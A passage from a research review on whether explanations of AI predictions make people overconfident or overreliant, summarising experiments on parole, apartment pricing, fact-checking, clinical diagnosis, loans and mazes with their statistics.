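People who saw predictions alone were slightly more confident than people who worked without AI (p < 0.03). People who saw predictions and rules did not differ significantly from either group. Their average confidence was almost certainly a little lower than with predictions alone, because each group had 100 people and a higher average would have differed even more clearly from that of the no-AI group.

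On the income cases, predictions made people more accurate, and adding the rules made no significant difference. On the reoffending cases, all three groups were about equally accurate. Yet the changes in confidence did not detectably differ between the two tasks. Predictions alone, without explanations, may therefore have made people more confident on the reoffending cases without making them more accurate.

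Participants may not have paid the rules much attention. They didn't take noticeably longer to decide when they had a rule to read. In comments afterwards, 34 of the 100 people who saw rules described using the AI, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions. Many of the others wrote that they had relied mainly on the facts of the case. An explanation can't do much to people's confidence if they don't read it, so the result is better evidence about offering explanations than about having people study them.

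Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right. Sixty rounds of that feedback could reduce overconfidence enough to cancel a small effect of the explanations. The loan officer gets no such correction, since she may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

The experiment could also have missed an effect as small as the one in the puzzle study. Suppose that people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a figure chosen for illustration. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

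$$0.6\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.085$$

A difference has to be about 0.17 points to count as statistically significant. If explanations really raised confidence by 0.20 points, an experiment with 27 people would detect the rise about two times in three. So few people could be enough because Cohen and colleagues compared each person's ratings with that person's earlier ratings, which removes the differences between naturally confident and naturally cautious people. But small experiments tend to overstate the effects they find, because only a large difference reaches significance, so the true rise may well be below 0.20.

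### Bars that warned of bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, used bar charts that looked like feature-importance explanations but showed how much each feature contributed to an AI's bias between ethnic groups. A dashed line showed how biased the AI was. The 48 participants, all US residents, decided whether to grant parole to people from a set of criminal records, which the researchers had altered so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a bar chart, in an order that varied between participants.

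Average confidence scores were nearly identical in the three conditions, at 16.60 alone, 16.36 with recommendations, and 16.46 with recommendations and bars. The 0.10-point gap between the last two is about 4% of a standard deviation. Accuracy also differed little, at 60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8%, although participants who saw the bars got more of their parole denials right (62.8% against 53.5%).

The researchers made up the recommendations and the charts. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss, and the bars came from a random-number generator. Because the bars held no information about the person applying for parole, the experiment partly tests the idea that any explanation, even an empty one, reassures people. The charts didn't raise people's confidence.

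It's only a partial test because half the charts showed heavy bias in the AI and half showed little. If the first kind lowered confidence and the second raised it, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Participants also found the charts hard to use. Their ratings of the system's usability fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100 when the charts appeared, and they identified the amount of bias correctly only 65% of the time. A chart that people struggle to read may not give them the feeling of understanding that is supposed to make them overconfident.

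The loan officer's chart, by contrast, is easy to read and presents debt and late payments as reasons to accept the prediction. So the parole result is a poor guide to how she would react.

### Fact-checks with the evidence to hand

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested written explanations on 208 crowd workers. Each participant saw eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents containing the evidence the model had used. They then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7.

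One group saw an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill claim, the explanation was that the claim misrepresented a quotation. According to the full quotation, a well-placed windmill could take three years or less to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Another group saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The remaining group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

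The explanations had no detectable effect on confidence, trust, or how often people used the AI's verdict. They didn't improve decisions either. The AI was right on half the claims. We count a choice as correct if the participant used a right verdict or declined a wrong one. Participants chose correctly 68.3% of the time with verdict explanations, 69.6% with explanations of certainty, and 68.7% with neither.

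Both groups that received explanations still rated them as more helpful than the control group rated its single sentence, and reported using them more often. An explanation can therefore seem helpful without making people surer of their decisions. The control group's sentence contained no reasons, yet people rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.12 for the verdict explanations.

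Access to the evidence documents probably explains much of this. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People without an explanation read the evidence instead, which could have made them just as confident as the others. The loan officer, by contrast, has no document that would settle whether her applicant will repay.

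The confidence question also had an unusual meaning in this experiment because participants could choose to do more research. Someone who made that choice could be extremely confident in it, a rating of 7, because she had no idea whether the claim was true. An explanation would therefore raise confidence ratings whether it made people surer of the verdict or surer that they needed to look further.

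### The results side by side

The table below leaves out the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, because of its conflicting figures for confidence.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Explanation | Confidence, AI output alone → with explanation | Accuracy, AI output alone → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | 27 students, visual puzzles | Heatmaps and written reasons, combined | 3.61 → 3.81 out of 5 | 49.8% → 48.8% |
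| Alufaisan and colleagues, 2020 | 300 crowd workers, income or reoffending | Short rules | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Daish and colleagues, 2026 | 48 crowd workers, parole | Bars showing sources of the AI's bias | 16.36 → 16.46 | 59.4% → 59.8% |
| Warren and colleagues, 2026 | 208 crowd workers, fact-checking | Written reasons for the verdict or the certainty | No significant difference | 68.7% → 68.3% or 69.6% |

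Explanations made no detectable difference to overall accuracy in any of these experiments, so any increase in confidence they caused was unjustified. The results for confidence are less consistent. Confidence rose in only one experiment, which was the smallest and had no separate control group.

None of the experiments that found no effect tested the kind of chart the loan officer sees, so they can't show that it is harmless. But they are evidence against a general rule that people become more confident whenever an AI's prediction comes with an explanation. If the effect exists, it probably depends on what the explanation contains and how closely people read it. In the puzzle experiment, participants saw the explanation at a separate stage with nothing else new on the screen, so it was hard to overlook. Crowd workers who saw the rules together with the case and the prediction could skip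 them. The puzzle result may therefore apply more to interfaces that draw more attention to the chart.

The AI's output alone raised confidence slightly in the 2020 experiment but not in the puzzle or parole experiments. Daish and colleagues note that their result seems to contradict earlier studies, in which people tended to be more confident with unexplained AI advice. How often the AI disagrees with people could explain some of the difference. An officer has reason to feel more confident if the model's predictions keep matching her own, and less confident if they don't. Experimenters who choose cases the AI often gets wrong, or who stop after a set number of disagreements, change how often the predictions match before anyone sees an explanation.

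### Longer answers from language models

The evidence for overconfidence is firmer when the explanation is fluent text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people saw a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations. With the model's default explanations, people tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reports that the experiments had 301 participants and that longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

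These people rated their confidence in the model's answer, not in a decision of their own. The two are the same for someone who simply adopts the answer, but they can differ for someone who has other information, like the loan officer who knows about the house sale.

The result supports the idea that more information makes people more confident whether or not it helps them. Researchers can also change the length while keeping the answer the same, so the comparison doesn't depend on people taking a second look. But a paragraph can express certainty through its wording, which a bar for late payments can't do. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. If people respond mainly to confident wording, a chart should affect them less than text does.

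A language model can also make people more accurate and leave them overconfident. Koch summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the smaller experiment, people who used a language model scored about three points above a normal baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points. That experiment didn't test explanations, so it can't show what effect they would have.

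A language model also wrote half of the explanations in the puzzle experiment. If participants saw text about as often as heatmaps, the average confidence rise of 0.20 points could have come from a 0.40-point rise with text and none with heatmaps. The experiment would then add to the evidence about fluent text but provide none about feature-importance explanations. Separate confidence figures for text and heatmaps would help but wouldn't settle the question, because the heatmaps explained the answers of a different model, which solved 87.9% of the puzzles in its own tests.

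## Do explanations make people follow wrong advice?

In some experiments, people who saw explanations were more likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. Other experiments found no difference, and in one task people who saw explanations were less likely to follow wrong advice. Even within one series of experiments on apartment prices, the effect appeared or disappeared with small changes in procedure.

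Following wrong advice is overreliance, which differs from overconfidence. A loan officer might refuse a good applicant because the model advised it, while only 55% sure that the refusal is right. She might follow the advice because she is short of time, or worried about being blamed if she overrules the model and the applicant defaults.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers estimated the selling prices of apartments. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. Most participants saw a model's predicted price before giving their final estimate. These participants all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions, but only some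 could see how the model calculated the price.

The simpler of the model's two versions added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The other version used all eight facts. The screen showed how much each feature added or subtracted, much like a feature-importance chart. A SHAP chart of the same model would measure each contribution relative to the average apartment instead of zero.

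A formula like this does reasonably well on ordinary apartments and badly on strange ones. To test whether people would notice, the researchers made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms squeezed into 726 square feet. The simple model priced it as follows:

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

In the first experiment, the model's price was $1.5 million, of which bathrooms accounted for $1,050,000. The mistake was visible in the formula, so the researchers expected participants who saw it to be better at correcting the price. Those participants were worse, estimating about $1.43 million on average, while participants who couldn't see the formula went down to about $1.31 million.

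The second-to-last apartment in the test was real, not imaginary, so people's estimates could be compared with its sale price. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000. The simple model predicted $1.19 million, and the eight-feature version predicted about $1.10 million. People who saw either version priced the apartment less accurately than a comparison group who had no model, and those who saw the calculation were less accurate than those who didn't.

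The next table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the calculation. The gap is in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The values were converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People compared | Procedure | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
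| 1 | 998 | Participants first guessed what the model would predict | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | The same, with prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | Participants first priced every apartment themselves | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Participants made no guess beforehand | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message flagged the apartment as unusual | 0.00 |

The effect is small to medium where it appears, and it disappears completely in two of the five rows.

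### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes, one of which is anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own price. Those who saw the simple formula guessed more accurately. In the first experiment, their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $239,000 for people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. When the model overpriced an apartment, a more accurate guess was a higher number, and people may have kept their own price close to it.

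The other possible cause is that the calculation drew people's attention away from the apartment. Someone busy reading coefficients may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants studied and priced each apartment before they saw the model, so they had another chance to notice anything unusual.

The fourth experiment helps to separate anchoring from inattention. It dropped the guess, yet the effect remained, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole cause. The warning removed the effect, as we'd expect if the problem was attention. Without the warning, people who saw the calculation gave an average estimate of $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million for the rest. With it, both groups averaged $1.27 million. Since the warning also lowered the estimates of people who didn't see the calculation, it seems that some of them had overlooked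 the bathrooms too. But the researchers didn't track what people looked at, so the attention account is still an inference.

Neither cause requires anyone to feel more confident. A distracted participant accepts a bad price because she hasn't noticed the problem, and she may have no strong opinion about the price.

On ordinary apartments, where following the model would have helped, seeing the calculation had small and inconsistent effects. People who saw it ended up about $12,000 further from the model's prices in the first experiment and about $12,000 closer in the third. Evidently, seeing the calculation doesn't make people follow a model more closely in general.

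These experiments provide evidence about reliance but don't show overconfidence. In three of the four, participants rated their confidence in the model's price and in their own estimate, but the published comparison concerns confidence in the model, which is closer to trust. In the first experiment, that confidence was 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale for people who saw the simple formula than for people who saw the eight-feature black box (d = 0.23), although the two groups followed the model about equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.07). The ratings people gave their own estimates couldn't have produced an overconfidence score either, because an error in dollars can't be subtracted from a rating out of five.

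### When agreeing more is bound to help

The harm from overreliance depends partly on how accurate the AI is compared with the people it advises. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, crowd workers trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, point out that any display that made people accept the AI's verdict more often would have improved their accuracy. The explanations in Lai and Tan's experiment made people more willing to accept the verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

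Zhang and colleagues looked for a display that would lead people to follow the AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong. They call this trust calibration, although much of what they observed was reliance, such as whether people let the AI decide. In principle, a feature-importance explanation could help. When the AI's confidence is low, perhaps no feature stands out, and a chart of short or evenly balanced bars might make the reader more cautious.

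The participants predicted whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one. The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight conditions. Some saw how often the AI was right on similar cases, for example "correct 8 times out of 10". These participants relied on the AI more when it was more certain. But their decisions didn't improve, and the researchers suggest that people may have lacked the knowledge to do better on the cases where the AI was weak.

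In the second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no perceivable effect on trust calibration. The chart therefore failed as a warning, but this result doesn't show that it made people follow more wrong advice or, separately, that it made them overconfident. The groups were as small as those in the first experiment, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

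In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) made the same criticism of earlier research as Zhang and colleagues. They listed eight results in which explanations seemed to help people, but in every one the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. One was the income task, on which people scored 65%, the AI 75%, and the two together 73%.

The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, but many failed a screening test, leaving about 100 in each group. Each participant classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and those who classified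 reviews earned a bonus for beating the AI's score.

All participants with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. For the reviews, some participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most towards the recommended answer. No automatic method could produce sensible explanations for the law-school questions, so one of the researchers wrote them using a preparation book.

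Overall accuracy hardly changed, and none of the explanations made a statistically significant difference on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the recommendation and percentage alone, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words.

Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases the AI got right from the ones it got wrong. Explanations of the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, but raised it by 5% on the book reviews.

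A small gain on many cases can hide a larger loss on a few. Suppose that highlights raise people's accuracy by 1 percentage point when the AI is right and lower it by 5 points when the AI is wrong. These figures are for illustration. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the overall change is

$$0.84 \times 1 - 0.16 \times 5 = 0.04 \text{ points}$$

which no experiment of this size could detect. With an AI that is wrong half the time, the same two changes would lower accuracy by 2 points. A lender who tested a chart only by its effect on overall accuracy could conclude that it was harmless, and find out otherwise when the economy changed and the model began to make more mistakes.

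### Skimming a review

Participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggest that highlights can lead people to follow wrong advice by encouraging them to read only part of the text. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% in the beer review task and 32% in the book review task said the highlights helped them read faster. One review had a favourable opening sentence but a negative ending, so someone who read only the highlighted opening would agree with the AI's wrong answer.

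Across all three tasks, only 5% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed described using explanations to check the AI. One wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times", which made that participant cautious. The designers of feature-importance explanations hoped people would use them this way, but in this experiment it was less common than using them to work faster.

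The book reviews also show why an explanation's effect can reverse. Most people could easily judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to ignore it. In the comments the researchers analysed, 30% of participants on the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer task and 11% on the law-school questions.

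The percentages on the screen showed how certain the AI was, and participants didn't rate their own certainty. The experiment therefore shows that explanations sometimes increased overreliance, but not whether they increased overconfidence. Someone who skims the text and relies on the AI may be less sure of her answer than someone who reads to the end.

### Car prices, with and without SHAP

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested the kind of explanation the loan officer sees. In March 2025, they recruited 200 people through Prolific to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Along with the recommendation, 102 participants saw SHAP values for a few of the car's features, while the other 98 saw no explanation. Nobody received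 feedback during the task.

The AI was a random forest with 98% accuracy in testing. To give participants enough errors to catch, the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was wrong on half the cars.

A harmful switch is a change from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and a helpful switch is a change from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Over the twelve cars, participants averaged 0.995 harmful switches and 0.600 helpful ones, so the advice made their answers slightly worse overall. More than half made no harmful switches.

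After the last car, participants rated in a questionnaire how well they could see the AI's reasoning, how competent it was at pricing cars, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues call the first rating perceived transparency, which is close to perceived understanding. They estimated how the ratings were linked to one another and to the switches.

They found that among people who gave the AI similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. This fits the designers' hope that people who can see an AI's reasoning will catch its errors. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible, and both of those ratings were linked to more harmful switches.

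Each link has a coefficient, and multiplying the coefficients along a path gives its strength. Adding the three paths gives the total effect:

$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.796 \times 0.265}_{\text{through competence}} + \underbrace{0.664 \times 0.327}_{\text{through responsibility}} \approx 0.173$$

The two indirect paths add up to 0.428, which outweighs the direct path. People who found the AI more transparent therefore made more harmful switches overall, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.015). They also made more helpful switches, and that total effect was almost identical, at 0.174.

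A loan officer might behave in the same way. The chart shows her that the model used the late payments, and she may remember that those belong to another customer with the same name. But if the chart also persuades her that the model is accurate, or that the decision isn't really hers, she may not look closely enough to remember.

### What the random assignment showed

The total of 0.173 is the effect of feeling that the AI is transparent, not the effect of showing people SHAP values. A lender would want to know the second effect before putting charts on its officers' screens. Matschak and colleagues assigned the SHAP values at random, so the simplest test is to compare the people who saw them with those who didn't.

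The correlation between seeing SHAP values and making harmful switches was 0.105. Combined with the averages and spreads in the paper, this implies about 1.14 harmful switches per person with SHAP values and 0.85 without. The difference of 0.29 isn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so SHAP values may have caused no extra harmful switches or as many as two for every three people.

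The SHAP values also did little to make the AI feel transparent. The link between seeing them and perceived transparency was 0.192. Multiplying that by 0.173, the link between perceived transparency and harmful switches, gives about 0.03, a very weak effect of SHAP on harmful switches along the proposed paths. Perceived transparency varied mostly among people who had seen the same screen.

Because of those differences, the competence and responsibility ratings can't establish a cause. The experiment randomly assigned who saw SHAP values, but not who trusted the AI. Someone who likes new technology may find any AI clear, consider it competent, and follow its advice, without one of these leading to another. The ratings would then be linked to the switches just as they would be if one caused the other.

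Participants also answered the questionnaire after making all their decisions, so switching answers could have caused their ratings. Someone who has just abandoned several of her own answers has a reason to believe that the AI was competent and should take some of the responsibility. Matschak and colleagues checked some alternative models, including one in which trust and responsibility influenced each other, but these don't test whether behaviour came first.

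The apparent benefit of transparency is also uncertain. The raw correlation between perceived transparency and harmful switches was positive (0.139). The direct path became negative only after the analysis held competence and responsibility constant, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045). Because perceived transparency and perceived competence correlated at 0.77, the estimate of the direct path relies heavily on the few people who rated one high and the other low.

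Researchers could test the responsibility path by directly changing how responsible people feel. Matschak and colleagues propose that software should remind people that the final decision is theirs. If a random half of participants saw that reminder and made fewer harmful switches than the rest, that would be much stronger evidence that responsibility is a cause. A similar experiment could change how competent people think the AI is by giving them different information about its past accuracy.

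The study also doesn't show whether participants were overconfident, because they rated the AI's competence, not their certainty about their final answers. Someone who hands responsibility to the AI could be quite unsure of an answer without minding, because she no longer regards it as hers.

### Clinicians advised by biased models

People who price cars in an online experiment have little at stake and no special knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case. Some of the AI advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients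 aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays as explanations.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The biased models made clinicians much less accurate, and the heatmaps didn't reliably prevent this. When the model was biased, clinicians were 2.3 percentage points more accurate with the heatmaps than without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped a little or slightly reduced accuracy.

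This result counts against the strongest version of both sides' arguments. The clinicians didn't recover most of the 11 points, though they should have if explanations exposed bad models to anyone with the right knowledge. They know which parts of a chest X-ray matter for pneumonia, much as Ribeiro and colleagues' students knew that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf. But the best estimate is that the heatmaps made the biased models slightly less harmful, whereas they should have increased the harm if explanations generally made people follow wrong advice. The clinicians evidently relied on bad advice with or without an explanation. The main result is about diagnostic accuracy, which can't by itself show whether they were overconfident.

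Experts can miss good AI advice more often than they rely on AI too much. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with their certainty and a written explanation, and then settled on a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the researchers put underreliance at 3.9% and overreliance at 1.7%.

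Explanations that cited clues in the question were associated with players giving up wrong answers 12% more often. Players were more persuaded by explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, and an AI that writes better explanations may also give better answers, so these associations don't show what effect the explanations had. They do fit the idea that people judge an explanation by how plausible it looks.

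### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines many experiments and can detect effects too small for any one of them to reveal. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better when an AI gave them predictions with explanations than when they had no AI. They found no effect on performance from adding explanations to the predictions.

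*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second difference was 0.23 on a scale much like Cohen's d, and it did not change significantly when the AI explained its output.

These averages agree with most of the individual experiments, in which explanations barely changed overall accuracy, but they are much less informative about wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues compared performance across all the cases in each experiment, and in the beer-review task a gain when the AI was right offset a loss when it was wrong. Averaging a hundred such experiments would give an effect near zero, even if explanations increased overreliance in every one.

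The comparison between experiments is also weak because researchers who included explanations may have chosen harder tasks or less accurate AIs than those who didn't. A meta-analysis can adjust for these differences only if the papers report them. Experiments that randomly assign explanations within the same task avoid this problem, so Schemmer and colleagues' narrower comparison is the better guide to the effect of explanations.

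A meta-analysis of overreliance would have to calculate it the same way for every experiment, using the cases the AI got wrong. Published summaries often don't allow this because researchers use different formulas for overreliance. Anyone pooling the experiments would need the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer for every decision. If the researchers had also asked for confidence as a percentage, the same data would show whether explanations made people more confident in their wrong answers.

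## When do explanations reduce overconfidence or overreliance?

In two experiments, professionals were less overconfident if, before starting the task, they saw an explanation of how the AI worked. Other experiments found that explanations reduced overreliance, mostly when they made the AI's answer easier to check.

### Professionals who became less sure of themselves

For *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) recruited 149 German estate agents and asked them to predict the listing prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price. The agents could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, but they had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction.

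A randomly chosen group of agents first saw global explanations of how the AI worked. These were SHAP plots of how the predicted price changed with each of eight features, such as living space and year of construction. The group also saw SHAP charts for three example apartments, but not for the apartments they had to price. All the agents then estimated what percentage of their own predictions would be correct.

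| | Without plots | With plots |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Correct predictions | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |

The agents who saw the plots were 14 points less overconfident, though still badly overconfident. Roughly ten of those points came from lower confidence. The rest came from slightly better predictions, and that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

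They also delegated more, handing over 54% of the apartments instead of 41%. When they kept an apartment, their predictions were off by about €290,000 on average, compared with €478,000 for agents who hadn't seen the plots. This improvement seems to come from choosing better which apartments to delegate, rather than from learning how to price them. To test this, the researchers made each agent decide whether to delegate one of the four apartments before she knew anything about it, so that she couldn't hand it over because it looked difficult. On these apartments, the plots made no difference to the agents' accuracy.

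In April 2025, the researchers ran a similar experiment with 200 finance and insurance workers on Prolific. Participants predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 real loans, half of which had defaulted. Overconfidence fell from 11.8 to 4.2 points among those who saw the explanations (p = 0.018). They delegated 59.1% of the loans, while the others delegated 53.5%. The resulting predictions were correct 66.0% of the time with explanations and 63.2% without.

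### Less confidence on the easy loans too

Participants in the loan experiment also rated their confidence in judging each loan. The researchers called a loan easy if at least 70% of people in an earlier study had judged it correctly without AI, and we can call the rest hard. Subtracting the earlier group's accuracy from the confidence ratings gives a rough idea of how well confidence matched the difficulty of each kind of loan.

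| Loans | Correct in the earlier study | Confidence without plots | Confidence with plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 46.2% | 67.5% (21.3 points too high) | 61.0% (14.8 points too high) |
| Easy | 80.5% | 69.8% (10.7 points too low) | 66.2% (14.3 points too low) |

Confidence fell further on the hard loans, so people became a little better at telling hard loans from easy ones. But it also fell on the easy loans, where people had already been too unsure. The working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* acknowledges this potential drawback.

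The overall result looks good partly because 70% of the loans were hard. If 70% had been easy, with the same ratings, the group's underconfidence would have grown from about one point to nearly six. Showing the same plots to loan officers who mostly handle simple applications might therefore make their calibration worse.

### Why the plots lowered confidence

The agents who saw eight plots were less confident than the rest, so more information does not always make people more confident, and not every explanation reassures them.

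Von Zahn and colleagues think people compared the AI's reasoning with their own. They imagine a loan officer who learns that the AI gives more weight than she does to whether an applicant is a new client. She then wonders whether she has been misjudging new clients. In the experiments, the effects appeared when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own.

Their theory also predicts that people become more confident when an explanation matches their own reasoning, but the researchers report an effect only when the explanation differed from that reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that familiar-looking explanations make people overconfident, at least when people see the explanation before they have a prediction to judge.

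The evidence about differing logic is weaker than the evidence that the plots lowered confidence. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the plots, but not whose reasoning differed from the AI's, and they relied on participants' own ratings of how well the two matched. In the apartment experiment, agents who had seen the plots held much the same beliefs about how the AI weighed each feature as agents who hadn't. It isn't obvious how the plots could have revealed a difference in reasoning without changing those beliefs.

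Perhaps the plots lowered agents' confidence just by making pricing look more complicated. Von Zahn and colleagues argue against this by noting that agents who saw the plots didn't expect the AI to be any less accurate. But an agent could easily decide that pricing is harder than she thought for a person and still manageable for a computer. An experiment could test the complexity explanation by showing some agents plots drawn to match their own beliefs. If their confidence fell as much as everyone else's, a difference between the AI's logic and their own couldn't be the cause.

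A loss of confidence is also useful only if the AI's logic is sound. If a model had learned a spurious pattern, its logic would differ from an expert's reasoning too, and its plots could make a good expert doubt herself needlessly. Von Zahn and colleagues mention this risk, but they didn't test a faulty model.

Participants in these experiments judged their own ability before they saw any prediction for the case in front of them. The loan officer, however, sees an 80% risk and a chart of reasons for it, which gives her a particular answer to agree with. The experiments give lenders some reason to try global plots when training officers, but they don't show that a chart beside each prediction would have the same effect.

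### Mazes and the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people often follow wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. The researchers tested this by asking participants which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

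Suppose a participant loses 100 units for a wrong answer and the AI is wrong on one maze in five. If she accepts its answers without checking, she loses 20 units per maze on average, so she should check only if that takes less than 20 units of effort. An easy maze might take 3 units to check by eye and 2 with the path drawn in, so she'll check either way. A hard maze might take 50 units by eye and 10 with the path, so she'll check only if she can see the path. These figures are invented, but they show why an explanation might make no difference on easy mazes and a large difference on hard ones.

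The first experiment, with 340 people, roughly confirmed this. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not on those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had also expected an effect at 25 by 25. In later experiments, people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation was easier to check. For example, a line on the maze is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right".

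Another of the experiments, with 114 people, varied the payment for a correct answer. When correct answers paid more, people followed the AI's wrong advice less often. Someone who is certain the AI is right has nothing to gain by checking, whatever the payment. The result suggests that some participants knew the AI might be wrong and accepted its answer anyway, which would be overreliance without overconfidence.

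The loan officer can read the chart in seconds, but it doesn't help her check whether the applicant will repay. By this account, the chart should do little to reduce overreliance, and paying her more for correct decisions would help only if she had a practical way to investigate further.

### Hard work and hard choices

An experiment with feature-importance explanations seems to have produced the opposite of the maze result. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people on Prolific chose which of five professions a short biography described. An AI suggested a profession, and 97 of the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that had counted most for or against that suggestion. The session took about 16 minutes, and participants received no feedback on their answers.

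The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI got wrong and measured how difficult each one was. They had participants classify some of the biographies without AI and recorded $a$, the share who gave the most common answer. The difficulty score was

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

where 0.2 is the lowest possible share when there are five options. If everyone agrees, the score is 0. If 84% agree, it is 0.2.

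On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answer less often than people who didn't. The gap shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed slightly more often. The change in the gap was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.039).

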